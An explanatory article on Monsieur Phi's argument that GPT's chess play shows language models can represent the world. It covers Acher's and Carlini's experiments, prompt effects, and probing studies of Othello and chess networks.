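# Monsieur Phi's video on GPT playing chess and whether language models represent the world

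## The video and its argument

Thibaut Giraud is a French philosopher who makes YouTube videos under the name Monsieur Phi. In 2025 he published a book on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

By April 2024, Monsieur Phi had released a French-language video on how OpenAI's GPT models play chess. OpenAI developed these models to continue text, and nobody programmed a chessboard or the rules of the game into them. But one of them, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, released in September 2023, plays whole games at roughly the level of a club player. If the model needs some internal record of where the pieces stand to play that well, then a program that only predicts words can still represent the things the words are about. This matters to philosophers because it would refute a common reason for dismissing language models.

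Few details of the video itself are documented. Mathieu Acher, a computer scientist who says he is interviewed in it, links to the video (YouTube identifier 6D1XIbkm4JE) and praises it in *Debunking the Chessboard*, the public code repository for his chess experiments with GPT models, but he gives neither its title nor its date. He also links to a thread on X in which Giraud followed up the video by testing how the wording of a prompt, the text given to a model, changes the model's moves. The thread's address encodes its posting date, 19 April 2024, so the video is no later than that. Acher does not describe Giraud's argument. The documented source for it is Giraud's book *La Parole aux machines*, which Grasset published in 2025.

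### Chess as text

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing. They compare its predictions with the token that actually comes next and adjust the model's parameters, of which there are billions, so that the true continuation gets a higher probability. For a text made of tokens w₁ to wₙ, the model's probability for the whole is

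P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

and training pushes the logarithm of this product up. To write, a program picks a token from the model's distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. No term in the formula stands for grammar, or geography, or chess.

People use language models in two ways. A completion model continues the text it receives, so if it gets the first half of a recipe, it writes the second. A chat model, the kind most people have used in ChatGPT, has had further training to answer messages in a dialogue. In *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) described gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as the last completion model that OpenAI still offered. OpenAI had also tuned it to follow instructions, as the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2023) pointed out in *Playing chess with large language models*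 in the week of the model's release. It still counts as a completion model because people use it to continue text with no dialogue around it.

Chess suits this treatment because games have a standard written form. A file in Portable Game Notation, or PGN, opens with a header that gives the event, the players, often their ratings, and the result. The moves follow. In "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6", White moves the king's pawn to the square e4, Black moves the king's pawn to e5, White moves a knight to f3, and Black moves a knight to c6. To let someone play against a completion model, a program sends the model a PGN text that stops where the model's next move should go, reads the move from the continuation, adds the opponent's reply, and sends the longer text back.

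PGN lists moves and never positions, which matters for the argument. "Nf3" gives the piece and the square where it lands, but not the square it came from, so a reader has to use the state of the board to work out which knight moved. If both knights could reach the same square, the writer adds a letter ("Nbd2" for the knight on the b-file). But if an enemy piece pins one knight to its own king, so that it cannot legally move, plain "Nd2" is enough, and the reader has to notice the pin. To know what stands on d2 after thirty moves, a reader must in effect replay the game.

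Players measure strength with the Elo rating, in which only the differences between ratings carry meaning. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, then A's expected score per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw ½, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two players with equal Elo ratings each expect to score half a point per game. A player rated 200 points higher than the opponent expects about 0.76, and one rated 400 points higher expects about 0.91. Acher's blog post on his experiments, also called *Debunking the Chessboard*, rates gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct at about 1750, with illegal moves in 16 percent of games.

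The video argues against the idea that language models are "stochastic parrots", as the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues called them in 2021. On this view, a model recombines fragments of the text it has absorbed according to their probabilities, without any meaning behind them. A model playing chess would then be repeating fragments of other people's games.

### From good moves to a represented board

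According to Carlini, computers had long been better than people at chess by September 2023, and machine-learning models had been better than the best humans for about five years, but those models were built for games. Their makers had to specify the eight-by-eight board, the different pieces, how each piece moved and the goal, and then train the model by having it play against itself. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was new because OpenAI did none of this. Adam Karvonen (2024), in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, found it "almost magical" that a model could learn to play well from random text off the internet.

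The reasoning from this fact to a claim about representation goes as follows.

1. The model receives text and returns text. It has no board in front of it, no list of legal moves and no chess engine to consult.
2. Games soon reach positions that occur in no record.
3. In those positions the model still plays mostly legal and sensible moves.
4. Keeping track of the board would explain this better than recalling recorded games would.
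5. So the fact that the model "only predicts words" does not rule out that it represents what the words are about.

None of these five sentences is a quotation from Giraud. Step 5 is close to a position he takes in the book, according to Gautier Anselin's review "Robots parleurs" (*La Vie des idées*, 7 May 2026). Giraud grants the critics that a language model calculates the probabilities of possible next words, but argues that the parrot image misses the essential point, which is that the system builds an internal representation of reality. Steps 1 to 4 are reconstructed from what Acher, Carlini and Karvonen wrote about the same model and from the arithmetic of chess. It is not documented whether Giraud goes through them on screen, or in what order.

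The claim about unrecorded positions is well founded. White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies, which makes 400 ways to begin, and after three moves by each side there are about 119 million. Most of these include bad moves that people rarely play, so a fairer count allows only three reasonable moves per turn. Twenty moves by each side then give 3⁴⁰ sequences, about 12 billion billion. Some of them reach the same position by different routes, but no archive of games could hold more than a tiny fraction of the total. The model also does not need a familiar start. *Debunking the Chessboard* reports that it played legal games to the end after strange openings, and with the black pieces.

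The argument depends mostly on the inference from good play to a tracked board. This is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on which rival explanations are considered. The counting above more or less rules out recall of whole games. A better rival is a large stock of local habits. For example, a capture often brings a recapture on the same square, a knight on f3 tends to go next to e5, g5 or d4, and castling happens early and only once. A network with enough habits of this kind might produce legal moves most of the time without representing the whole board anywhere. Occasional illegal moves would be unsurprising both from such a network and from one that tracks the board but sometimes gets a square wrong.

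These two hypotheses are hard to tell apart from the moves alone. It would help to look inside the network for internal representations, in the fairly strict sense of patterns of activity that track some feature of the game, such as the piece on a given square, and that the network uses to produce its next move. OpenAI did not release the parameters of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, so outside researchers could not check.

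Giraud's book then turns to networks whose internal activity researchers could examine. Karvonen had made the same connection in January 2024, when he wrote that he was interested in both the chess play of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and the finding that a small network trained only on Othello moves tracks the state of the board. Anselin relates a chess example from the book, in which a network had learned from games in standard notation and the activity of certain artificial neurons varied with whether a piece stood on a given square. When researchers changed the activity of those neurons, the network's subsequent moves changed in a way that was consistent with the piece being absent. Anselin compares this with neuroscience, where a group of neurons counts as the representation of an object if it fires systematically when someone perceives or thinks of the object. The chess result is somewhat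 stronger evidence than this comparison suggests. A correlation between the neurons' activity and the piece could be a by-product that plays no part in choosing the move, and the change in moves after the intervention is evidence against that.

Anselin cautiously concludes that it is "as if" the model had extracted a general picture of chess, with its board, its rules and a fairly sound strategy, from lists of moves, apart from a few failures. The network in question is a different model from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. It shows that training on game records can produce a representation of the board, which makes it much more plausible that OpenAI's model has one too but does not prove it.

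### The book, and a critic

*La Parole aux machines* is 480 pages long and covers much more than chess. The bookseller's description on legrandj.eu introduces the book's theme with the observation that people can no longer be certain a human wrote the words in front of them. The book's opening thesis is that "we have lost the monopoly on language". Anselin identifies two French authors in particular as its targets, the philosopher Raphaël Enthoven and the engineer Luc Julia, who wrote *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* ("Artificial intelligence does not exist").

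The book also helps explain how people came to discover that GPT could play chess. In older, "symbolic" artificial intelligence, engineers wrote out a solution people already had as rules, and every step of the computation matched an instruction. The steps of a network that adjusts its own parameters cannot be read this way, so nobody can tell beforehand what it will be able to do. People recognise a capability once somebody finds a prompt that brings it out. Giraud argues that because the possible prompts are practically endless, it is very difficult and perhaps impossible to establish conclusively that a model cannot do a task. For example, Acher found OpenAI's chat models much more brittle at chess than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and someone who had tried only the chat models could easily have concluded that GPT models do not play chess.

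Tracking a chessboard falls well short of understanding, and Giraud connects the two through functionalism. This is the theory that a state counts as a belief or a desire because of its causal relations to other states and to behaviour, whatever material it is made of. On this view, a computer with the same functional organisation as a brain could in principle have comparable mental states. The chess research appeals to functionalists because a pattern of activity that depends on whether a knight stands on f3, and that influences the next move, has a simple version of the role they look for in a belief about the knight. A reader who rejects functionalism can accept every finding about chess networks and still deny that anything in them believes or understands.

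John Searle's Chinese room is the best-known argument on that side. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of instructions, receives Chinese characters from outside, and follows the book to send suitable characters back. People outside think the room understands Chinese, but the person inside understands none, and Searle concludes that a machine could talk without understanding a word. Giraud answers that Searle has picked the wrong level of description. The person is only one part of the system, and Giraud thinks it would make sense to attribute any understanding of Chinese to the whole arrangement of person, rule book and room. Philosophers call this the systems reply. Searle responded that the person could memorise the book, so that no larger system remained, and would still understand no Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply say that the memorised rules would then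 amount to a second system in the same head.

A chess version of the room may help separate understanding from representation. Suppose the person receives strings such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3" and, after each one, follows instructions to write and erase marks on a sheet with sixty-four boxes. The person doesn't know that this is a game, but the sheet tracks the board, and without it the answers would go wrong. People can dispute whether the room understands chess, but it seems hard to deny that it contains a representation of the board. The argument about next-word prediction requires only that representation.

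Anselin admires the book as an explanation of the technology and does not contest what it reports about internal representations. He mainly doubts that humans have lost their monopoly on language. He agrees that language models now rival people if speaking means producing coherent text in an exchange indistinguishable from a conversation with a human, but he thinks the answer is less clear if speaking requires intention, lived experience and a place in social practices. Giraud describes language models as simulators rather than agents, yet he seems to grant them some degree of what his typology calls autonomy of values, the power to modify one's own principles. Anselin finds this too anthropomorphic and would rather speak of a complex statistical system whose results become unpredictable when conditions change. He also regrets that the book leaves out the philosopher Michel Bitbol, who ties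 cognition to a living body and is wary of using words like "attention" and "understanding" for purely computational processes.

The book contains some possible replies to this. A functionalist will say that intention, like other mental states, is defined by its role, so a machine could have it. Lived experience is harder to explain this way, and Giraud examines whether language models share structural properties with the systems that certain neuroscientific models of consciousness describe. He also accuses some defenders of human uniqueness of a motte-and-bailey fallacy, because they announce that a machine will never manage some particular task and, once one does, retreat to a vague and ineffable difference. That accusation does not obviously apply to Anselin, since intention and social practice are definite enough to argue about and he himself warns against the temptation of the ineffable.

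Anselin takes another objection from Éloïse Boisseau, who describes a "metonymical trap" in which people credit the machine with an intelligence that actually depends on what they do with its output. Anselin does not apply this objection to chess. It would apply in part, since "Nf6" is a chess move only because people have a practice of reading it as one. The objection is weaker when it comes to legality. A generous reader can find sense in a vague paragraph, but a program that checks the rules will reject an illegal move however anyone reads it. And when researchers alter the activity that stands for one piece and the later moves change to match, that change happens in the network and does not depend on a reader's interpretation. Boisseau's warning is stronger against the further claim that the model is *playing* chess, since people ordinarily take the word to imply a wish to win.

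## How well the model played, and how the prompt changed it

OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on 18 September 2023. Late that evening, Grant Slatton (2023) corrected himself on X, announcing that the model could play chess at around 1800 Elo. He had earlier given gpt-4, a chat model, long instructions, descriptions of the board and requests to reason step by step, but it had lost badly to an engine that looks only one move ahead. The new model beat Stockfish, a very strong open-source chess program with adjustable strength, at level 4, which Slatton put at about 1700 Elo. It lost "respectably" to level 5, at about 2000.

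The prompt that worked imitated the record of a grandmaster game. Mathieu Acher used one of the same kind later that month. Without its dates, titles and time controls, it looks like this:

```
[Event "FIDE World Championship Match 2024"]
[White "Carlsen, Magnus"]
[Black "Nepomniachtchi, Ian"]
[Result "1-0"]
[WhiteElo "2885"]
[BlackElo "2812"]

1.
```

The text ends where White's first move would go, and each later request repeats the header followed by the moves so far. The model retains nothing between requests, so it processes the whole game again for every move.

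### A model that plays what people play

Carlini connected the model to a bot on Lichess, a free chess site, so that anyone with an account could challenge it. He had not seen it make an illegal move in at least a few thousand moves. The closest it came was when a colleague castled kingside, which PGN writes as "O-O". The model added "-O", which turned the colleague's move into queenside castling, "O-O-O", instead of making its own move. Carlini fixed this by adding a space.

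He stressed that the model produces the likeliest continuation of the text, whether or not it helps to win. This is usually a good move because most of the games people post online are good ones. He illustrated the difference with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings the king out on the second move (1. e4 e5 2. Ke2). The sensible reply is to develop a piece, but the model answered 2... Ke7, even though the header named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen. That is one of the worst moves available but a rather good prediction, since people who meet the Bongcloud often copy it, as happened in a game between Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura.

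Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) measured the imitation more systematically in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*. They tested how often several systems predicted the move a person actually made in blitz games on Lichess. They left out the first five moves of each game, where memorised openings would help, and moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct predicted 53.7 percent of the human moves, compared with 51.6 percent for Maia, a family of networks trained on human games to predict human moves, and 55.7 percent for the team's own model.

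Carlini also tried the model on several thousand tactical puzzles from Lichess. Because the model needs a list of moves rather than a position, he had to trace each puzzle back to the game it came from. The results were uneven. The model solved one puzzle, rated 2600, by finding a queen capture that looks losing, but it missed an obvious pawn push in another position.

He then kept the puzzle positions but changed the moves that led to them. The same position can arise through many sequences of moves, and a program called proofgame finds legal but absurd ones, in which players give away their queens. Given these sequences, the model solved only about half as many puzzles. An ordinary chess engine would do equally well with either history, because its choice of move depends only on the current position.

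Carlini offered two explanations. Absurd moves suggest weak players, so a model that imitates players may go on to predict weak moves. Or the strange sequence may have damaged the model's "world model", its internal record of the board and of how moves change it. The difference matters for Giraud's argument, because if the first explanation is right, the model could track the board correctly and still play badly, but if the second is right, it tracks the board properly only in familiar kinds of games. We cannot tell from the puzzle scores which is right, but counting illegal moves in strange games would help.

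### 878 games

Acher supplied such a count on 30 September 2023. Most of the claims on X rested on a few games, with one prompt and one opponent, so he automated the games and varied the conditions on a budget of 100 dollars. He gives the total as 858 games in his summary, but his figures for the separate models add up to 878. The opponents were Stockfish, at levels with estimated ratings from 1300 to 2000, and a program that picks legal moves at random.

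| Model | Opponent | Games | Games with an illegal output |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Stockfish | 439 | 70 (16%) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Stockfish, after random opening moves | 73 | 2 (3%) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | random mover | 61 | 16 (26%) |
| gpt-4 | Stockfish | 94 | 30 (32%) |
| gpt-4 | random mover | 85 | 26 (31%) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Stockfish | 30 | 28 (93%) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | random mover | 23 | 17 (74%) |
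| text-davinci-003 | both | 73 | 72 (99%) |

The 16 percent in the first row overstates how badly the model played. In 49 of those 70 games the illegal output was "1-0", the notation for a win by White, and in four more it was the fragment "1-". The model was playing Black in all but one of the "1-0" games, so the output reads as a resignation. Acher ran the 48 final positions through Stockfish and found a forced mate in 19, a large advantage in 25 and an unclear position in four. He considered "1-0" an accident of text completion, but one based on an accurate assessment of the position. The header may have contributed, since it lists "1-0" as the result before the first move. That would make the model more likely to end a game with "1-0", and less likely to write "0-1" when it is losing as White.

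Another six outputs were pawn promotions that omitted the new piece ("gxh8=" instead of "gxh8=Q"), and five were the beginnings of comments, which annotated games contain in curly brackets. The remaining six were moves that broke the rules of chess, and they occurred in 1.4 percent of the games. By Acher's count, the model made 23,066 moves against Stockfish, of which 0.3 percent were illegal in any sense. The six real errors come to about one move in 3,800. The games lasted 50 moves on average and up to 174, so the errors did not simply accumulate once a game had moved beyond familiar positions.

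Acher examined eight illegal moves by hand, apparently these six and the two from the games with random openings. In three, the model moved a pinned piece and exposed its own king. In another three, a piece jumped over one in its way. Once a pawn captured a pawn of its own side, and once a pawn moved to a square it could not reach.

The games with random openings bear most directly on Carlini's puzzle. The model had to continue against Stockfish from positions that normal play would not produce, and it made an illegal move in two of 73 games. That is a slightly higher rate of real errors than in ordinary games, but two cases are too few to support a conclusion. Against an opponent that moved at random throughout, all 16 illegal outputs were unfinished promotions or comments, and the model won 44 of the 45 legal games and drew the other. The model could therefore mostly follow very strange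 games. This favours Carlini's explanation by imitation for the poor puzzle results, although proofgame's sequences may well be stranger than ten random moves.

In an early report, the X user nabeelqu tried Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, and got an illegal move on move two from several starting positions. If the model's record of the board always begins from the standard arrangement, it would be wrong from the start in such a game, but memorised habits of play would fail too.

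The other models did much worse. gpt-4 made illegal moves that ended 30 of its 94 games against Stockfish, and almost all of these were real errors rather than stray notation. Acher rated it at about 1300. gpt-3.5-turbo completed two legal games against Stockfish and lost both. text-davinci-003 completed only one of its 73 games, which it lost in 16 moves. It was also a completion model, so its result counts against Slatton's conclusion that chat training makes models worse at chess and that "the pure completion model succeeds".

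The comparison with the chat models is not quite even, because Acher had to give them the game as a series of separate messages. *fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, a post from a training programme for alignment researchers, reports that gpt-3.5-turbo, after further training on chess, gave much better results when the game so far was written as a single block of notation.

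### From a score to a rating

In the 369 games against Stockfish that stayed legal, the model scored 142 points. That is 142/369, or 38.5 percent. Acher turned this into a rating with the method of FIDE, the international chess federation, in which

performance rating = average rating of the opponents + dp

and dp depends on the percentage score. In the table that FIDE (2022) had in force at the time, a score of 0.38 corresponds to a dp of −87. Acher's result was 1743, so his opponents must have averaged about 1830. If the 70 illegal games count as defeats, the score falls to 142/439, or 32.3 percent. The table gives −133 for 0.32, and the rating comes out at 1696.

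The Elo formula gives nearly the same answer when solved for the rating difference:

D = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

The rating difference is −81 for p = 0.385 and −128 for p = 0.323, which would put the model at about 1749 and 1701 respectively. The weak point is the opponents' ratings rather than the arithmetic. Those ratings are estimates that others calibrated for a particular version of Stockfish, and Acher warned that they should be taken with caution.

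The lower figure seems fairer, because nearly all the "1-0" games were lost or close to lost when the model ended them, and leaving them out removes defeats from its record. But both figures also mix results from two settings of temperature, a number that controls how a program picks tokens from the model's probabilities. At temperature T, the program picks a token of probability P with a chance proportional to P^(1/T). As T approaches 0, it picks the most likely token nearly every time, and at higher values it picks less likely tokens more often.

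With all games counted, the model's rating was 1742 at temperature 0 and 1519 at temperature 0.8. Illegal outputs were also more common at the higher temperature. Acher's counts imply that they occurred in 41 of 338 games at temperature 0 (12 percent) and in 29 of 101 at 0.8 (29 percent), though he thought the effect was slight. His final estimate of 1750, give or take 50, is best read as the model's strength when it plays its most likely moves.

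### A beginner's trap and the names in the header

After Giraud's video came out in spring 2024, he and Acher examined a single position in the repository *gptchess*, the one after 1. e4 e5 2. Bc4 Nc6 3. Qh5. White's queen and bishop both attack the pawn on f7, and White threatens mate by taking it with the queen. Black can play g6, which blocks the queen's path to f7 and attacks the queen. Beginners often play Nf6, which also attacks the queen but allows 4. Qxf7 mate. The position is a good test of imitation because the right move and the popular mistake are both well known.

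Giraud tried different prompts on this position and suggested the experiment to Acher, who tried more. In a short summary, Acher says that the prompt significantly affects how well GPT models play, "at least on this position", and that intuitive patterns of prompt lead to one move or the other. He had not yet written up the work, and the summary includes no percentages.

Yosha Iglesias, a chess master who taught herself to program for the purpose, explored the same sensitivity. Her article *Oracle* gives the probabilities of replies to this attempt at a quick mate under two headers. When the header describes an imaginary classical game between Carlsen (2882) and Kasparov (2851), g6 has a probability of 99.5 percent. When it describes a blitz game between "Jane" (608) and "John" (602), the fatal Nf6 has a probability of 29 percent.

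The 99.5 and the 29 come from Oracle, a program that Iglesias built on top of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to predict human moves. Oracle rescales the model's probabilities for the legal moves so that they add up to one, then uses Stockfish to help adjust them according to the players' rating, the time control, how bad a move is, and whether and how soon it allows a forced mate. This adjustment should have an especially strong effect on a blunder that allows immediate mate, so the two figures don't show how much of the contrast was already in the language model.

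Another of her examples shows how large the added part can be. In a blitz game, Nakamura played a natural-looking pawn move that allowed mate in one. As she changed the header from bullet to blitz to classical, Oracle's probability for the blunder fell, to below half a percent with the classical header, while the model's own probabilities stayed about the same.

Iglesias's comparison of the raw model with Oracle helps explain why a model that predicts grandmasters' moves so well plays at a rating of only about 1750. In fast games between Carlsen and Nakamura, the model's most likely move, with illegal moves removed, matched the move played 60 percent of the time, compared with 61.5 percent for Oracle. But about 5.5 percent of the model's predicted moves were blunders, against about 2.5 percent of the players' own moves. She attributes the extra blunders to the model's inability to calculate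 ahead. Slatton had similarly noticed that after making a bad move, the model could often predict the reply Stockfish used to punish it.

For weak players the error goes the other way. In games between players rated around 900, the model predicted fewer blunders than people made. Iglesias compares this to the wisdom of crowds. If a hundred weak players each choose a move, most may choose a bad one, but their mistakes are spread over many different moves, while the good move gets the most votes. A program that always plays the most likely move will then play better than the people it imitates.

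These results are compatible with Acher's earlier finding that the header barely matters. He had replaced the world championship match with a tournament in Rennes between the made-up players "MVL, Magnus" and "Ivanchuk, Ian", and the model's rating at temperature 0 was 1752, against 1742 before. But the new header still gave the players grandmaster-level ratings, 2737 and 2612, so he hadn't tested a header for beginners. The model's rating also averages over thousands of positions, and in most of them a strong and a weak player might well choose the same move. And at temperature 0, a header can raise the probability of a blunder from almost nothing to 29 percent without changing the move, as long as another move remains more likely. Acher's result shows that the model plays about as well without Carlsen's name, but not how far a header for two 600-rated players would lower its rating.

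The people who ran these experiments interpreted the results differently. Carlini had doubted that language models could have world models, but he wrote that this one was somehow maintaining a model of the chessboard. Iglesias had thought of language models as stochastic parrots until a few months before she built Oracle. She was struck that the model did just as well on games played after its training data ended, and she asked whether it has an internal representation of chess but left the question open.

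Acher was impressed too. He called it "mind-blowing" that a text completion model could reach this level without anyone giving it the rules. But he said he disagreed when another experimenter, Joel Eriksson, cited such games as evidence against critics who deny that language models reason or build world models. Acher thought the remaining illegal moves suggested that the system had not fully worked out the rules, even though the game is simple and the system had perhaps seen an immense number of examples. He compared these illegal moves to the hallucinations of chatbots.

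He seems right to be cautious about treating the games as proof, but the illegal moves are weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the board. Most of them were not chess errors, and even a model that tracks the board would move a queen through a piece if its record of the board were missing that piece.

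## What researchers found inside networks trained on game moves

A program can make legal moves almost all the time without keeping any record of the board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game like Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move unless that column is full, so on a grid 1,000 rows high its move is legal in more than 99 percent of positions. A random move is much less likely to be legal in chess, but the example shows why the low rate of illegal moves that Acher measured does not by itself establish that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct tracks the board.

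Researchers can go further if they have a network's parameters. At every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations, which the next layer takes as input. If the network tracks the board, those numbers should contain the position in some form. A researcher can look for it with a probe, a small classifier trained to read one feature, such as the content of a square, from the activations. An accurate probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. To test that, the researcher changes the activations until the probe's output indicates a different board, then checks whether the predicted moves change to match.

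### Othello-GPT

*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed chess for studying how language models follow a changing situation, because researchers know the exact position after every move. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues chose a simpler game and looked inside a network trained on Othello moves.

Othello starts with four discs in the centre of an eight-by-eight board. Two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing a disc. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The record of a game lists only the squares where players put their discs, so a reader has to work out every capture since a disc was placed to know its colour.

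Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square outside the centre, and nothing in the input indicated that C4 is next to B4. Before training, the network's most likely next move was illegal 93.29 percent of the time. After training, it was illegal 0.01 percent of the time on games the network had not seen. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This excluded a quarter of all possible games, but the second copy still erred only 0.02 percent of the time on games it could not have seen.

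They then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. Linear probes, the simplest kind, were wrong at least 20 percent of the time, not much better than the roughly 27 percent on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which are small networks themselves, were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time on the seventh layer. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), raises the worry that such a probe may be computing the board itself from a list of moves in the activations. But the nonlinear probes were wrong about 26 percent of the time on the untrained network, which suggests that their low error rate came mostly from what the network learned in training.

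The intervention is better evidence. To change the probe's reading of E6 from a white disc to a black one, for example, Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activations in small steps. They repeated this from the fourth layer to the last because later layers otherwise tended to undo the change. They left the list of moves in the input unchanged. They then took the network's N most likely moves, where N was the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. Judged against the edited board, the predictions had an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it.

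They did this for 1,000 positions, and then another 1,000 that no legal game can reach. In the impossible positions, the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game could have included these positions, so the network must have been applying something like the rules of Othello to the edited board.

### Why "mine" and "yours" worked better

A linear probe multiplies the activations by fixed weights and adds up the results. For one square it computes

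p = softmax(Wx)

where x is the list of 512 activations and W has three rows of weights, one for each label. Each row gives a score s, and softmax turns the three scores into probabilities by dividing each e^s by the sum of all three.

In a simplified example for one square, x has only two numbers, (1, 1), and the rows are (1, 1) for "mine", (−1, 1) for "yours" and (0, −2) for "empty". The scores are 1 + 1 = 2, −1 + 1 = 0 and 0 − 2 = −2. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 1 and 0.14, which add up to about 8.52. The probe therefore gives "mine" a probability of 87 percent, "yours" 12 percent and "empty" 2 percent, after rounding.

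"Mine" means a disc of the player whose turn it is. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tried the labels "mine" and "yours" on the network that Li and colleagues had trained. Their linear probes reached 99.6 percent accuracy with these labels, compared with about 75 percent with black and white.

A little algebra shows how the labels can matter this much. Let m be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m × t = +1. A linear probe given m and t can only compute a score of the form am + bt + c, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The scores for the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2c, so c must be positive. But the scores for the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), also add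 up to 2c, so c must be negative, and no weights can satisfy both conditions. A nonlinear probe can approximate m × t, which is why it had succeeded with the black and white labels.

The 75 percent figure fits this explanation. About 53 percent of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the others would be right about 76 percent of the time. The network's own labels also make sense, because the rules of Othello are the same for both players. Some of its attention heads, which fetch information from earlier in the sequence, used only one player's moves.

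A linear code also makes intervention simple. In the two-number example, adding twice the "yours" row to x gives (1 − 2, 1 + 2) = (−1, 3). The scores become 2, 4 and −6, and the probe assigns "yours" a probability of 88 percent. Nanda and colleagues did the same with the real activations, adding one vector at each layer, and the errors in predicted moves fell from 2.72 to 0.10. When they erased a disc instead of flipping it, the errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02. The success of a linear probe also largely answers the worry that probes compute the board themselves, because a linear probe has very little capacity to do so.

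It is less obvious why a network trained to predict the next move would keep track of squares that don't affect that move. This may be partly because a transformer, the type of network behind GPT models, can reuse what it computed at one move to predict later ones, and ordinary training rewards this. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares an ordinary Othello network with a "myopic" one, whose training leaves out the reward for helping later predictions. The myopic network represented the board much less. It also trained less stably and predicted worse, so the missing reward may not fully explain the difference.

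### A chess network trained on human games

Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 112,000 tournament games of Othello. It did worse than the one trained on random games, and its most likely move was illegal 5.17 percent of the time. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that it had been trained on too few games. He trained two networks on 16 million human chess games from Lichess, given as PGN text and read one character at a time.

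The larger network has 16 layers and 50 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model. It made legal moves 99.8 percent of the time and scored 64 percent against the weakest level of Stockfish, which is rated about 1300. The Elo formula puts the network at roughly 1400. By the tenth turn, none of 100 sampled games still matched a game in the training data.

A chess square can be empty or hold one of six types of piece from either side, which gives 13 possibilities. Karvonen's linear probes used the "mine" and "yours" labels and classified 99.6 percent of squares correctly, compared with about 75 percent on an untrained network. Another probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with about 70 percent on an untrained network. The players' skill is not recorded in the moves, but knowing it helps to predict them.

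To test whether the network used its internal representation of the board, Karvonen chose positions in which it was about to move a particular piece. He subtracted the vector for that piece from the activations, left the PGN text unchanged and sampled five new moves. Judged against a board without the piece, only 40.5 percent of the unedited network's moves were legal, mostly because it kept moving the missing piece, compared with 92 percent after the edit. The result closely matches the chess example in Giraud's book. The editing was imperfect, and Karvonen found that deleting one pawn also made the network's representation of other pawns less clear.

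He edited skill in a similar way. He took the average activations in games between strong players, subtracted the average for weak players, and added the difference to the network's activations. This raised the network's score against Stockfish only slightly in games from the normal starting position, from 69.6 to 72.3 percent. When the games began with 20 random moves, the score rose from 16.7 to 43.2 percent. The skill probe had classified 99.4 percent of such games as played by weak players, so the network was apparently playing badly in part because it was predicting the moves of bad players. Carlini had considered the same explanation for why OpenAI's model failed on puzzles with absurd histories. Since the score stayed well below 69.6 percent, something else may also have gone wrong in those positions.

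### Local rules that add up to a board

A person following a game of Othello updates the board after each move. Othello-GPT can't do this for a whole game, because it has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. Researchers who examined the inside of the network in 2024 found many narrow rules instead. One neuron, for example, responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4, and it shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". It doesn't respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It is sometimes wrong, and later layers then have to correct it. The researchers thought the network probably computes the whole board from a large collection of such rules, though they could not rule out that it also uses a more compact method.

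This is a good objection to the idea that the network has discovered the rules of Othello in the form a person would state them. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the network represents the board. In Othello-GPT, local rules produce the representation of the board, and editing that representation changes the moves. Local habits seemed to be an alternative to tracking the board only when the moves were the sole evidence. Such a network would probably still fail in rare arrangements that its rules do not cover.

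The network can also find legal moves without relying on its full representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its representation of the whole board became correct. Late in the game, when few squares are empty, simpler cues may be enough. Their interventions still worked at that stage, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

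Some game networks go beyond local rules. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, represents future moves internally and relies on those representations in some positions. But Leela receives the board as input, so this finding is not evidence that a network can reconstruct a board from text.

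### Tests for a coherent world

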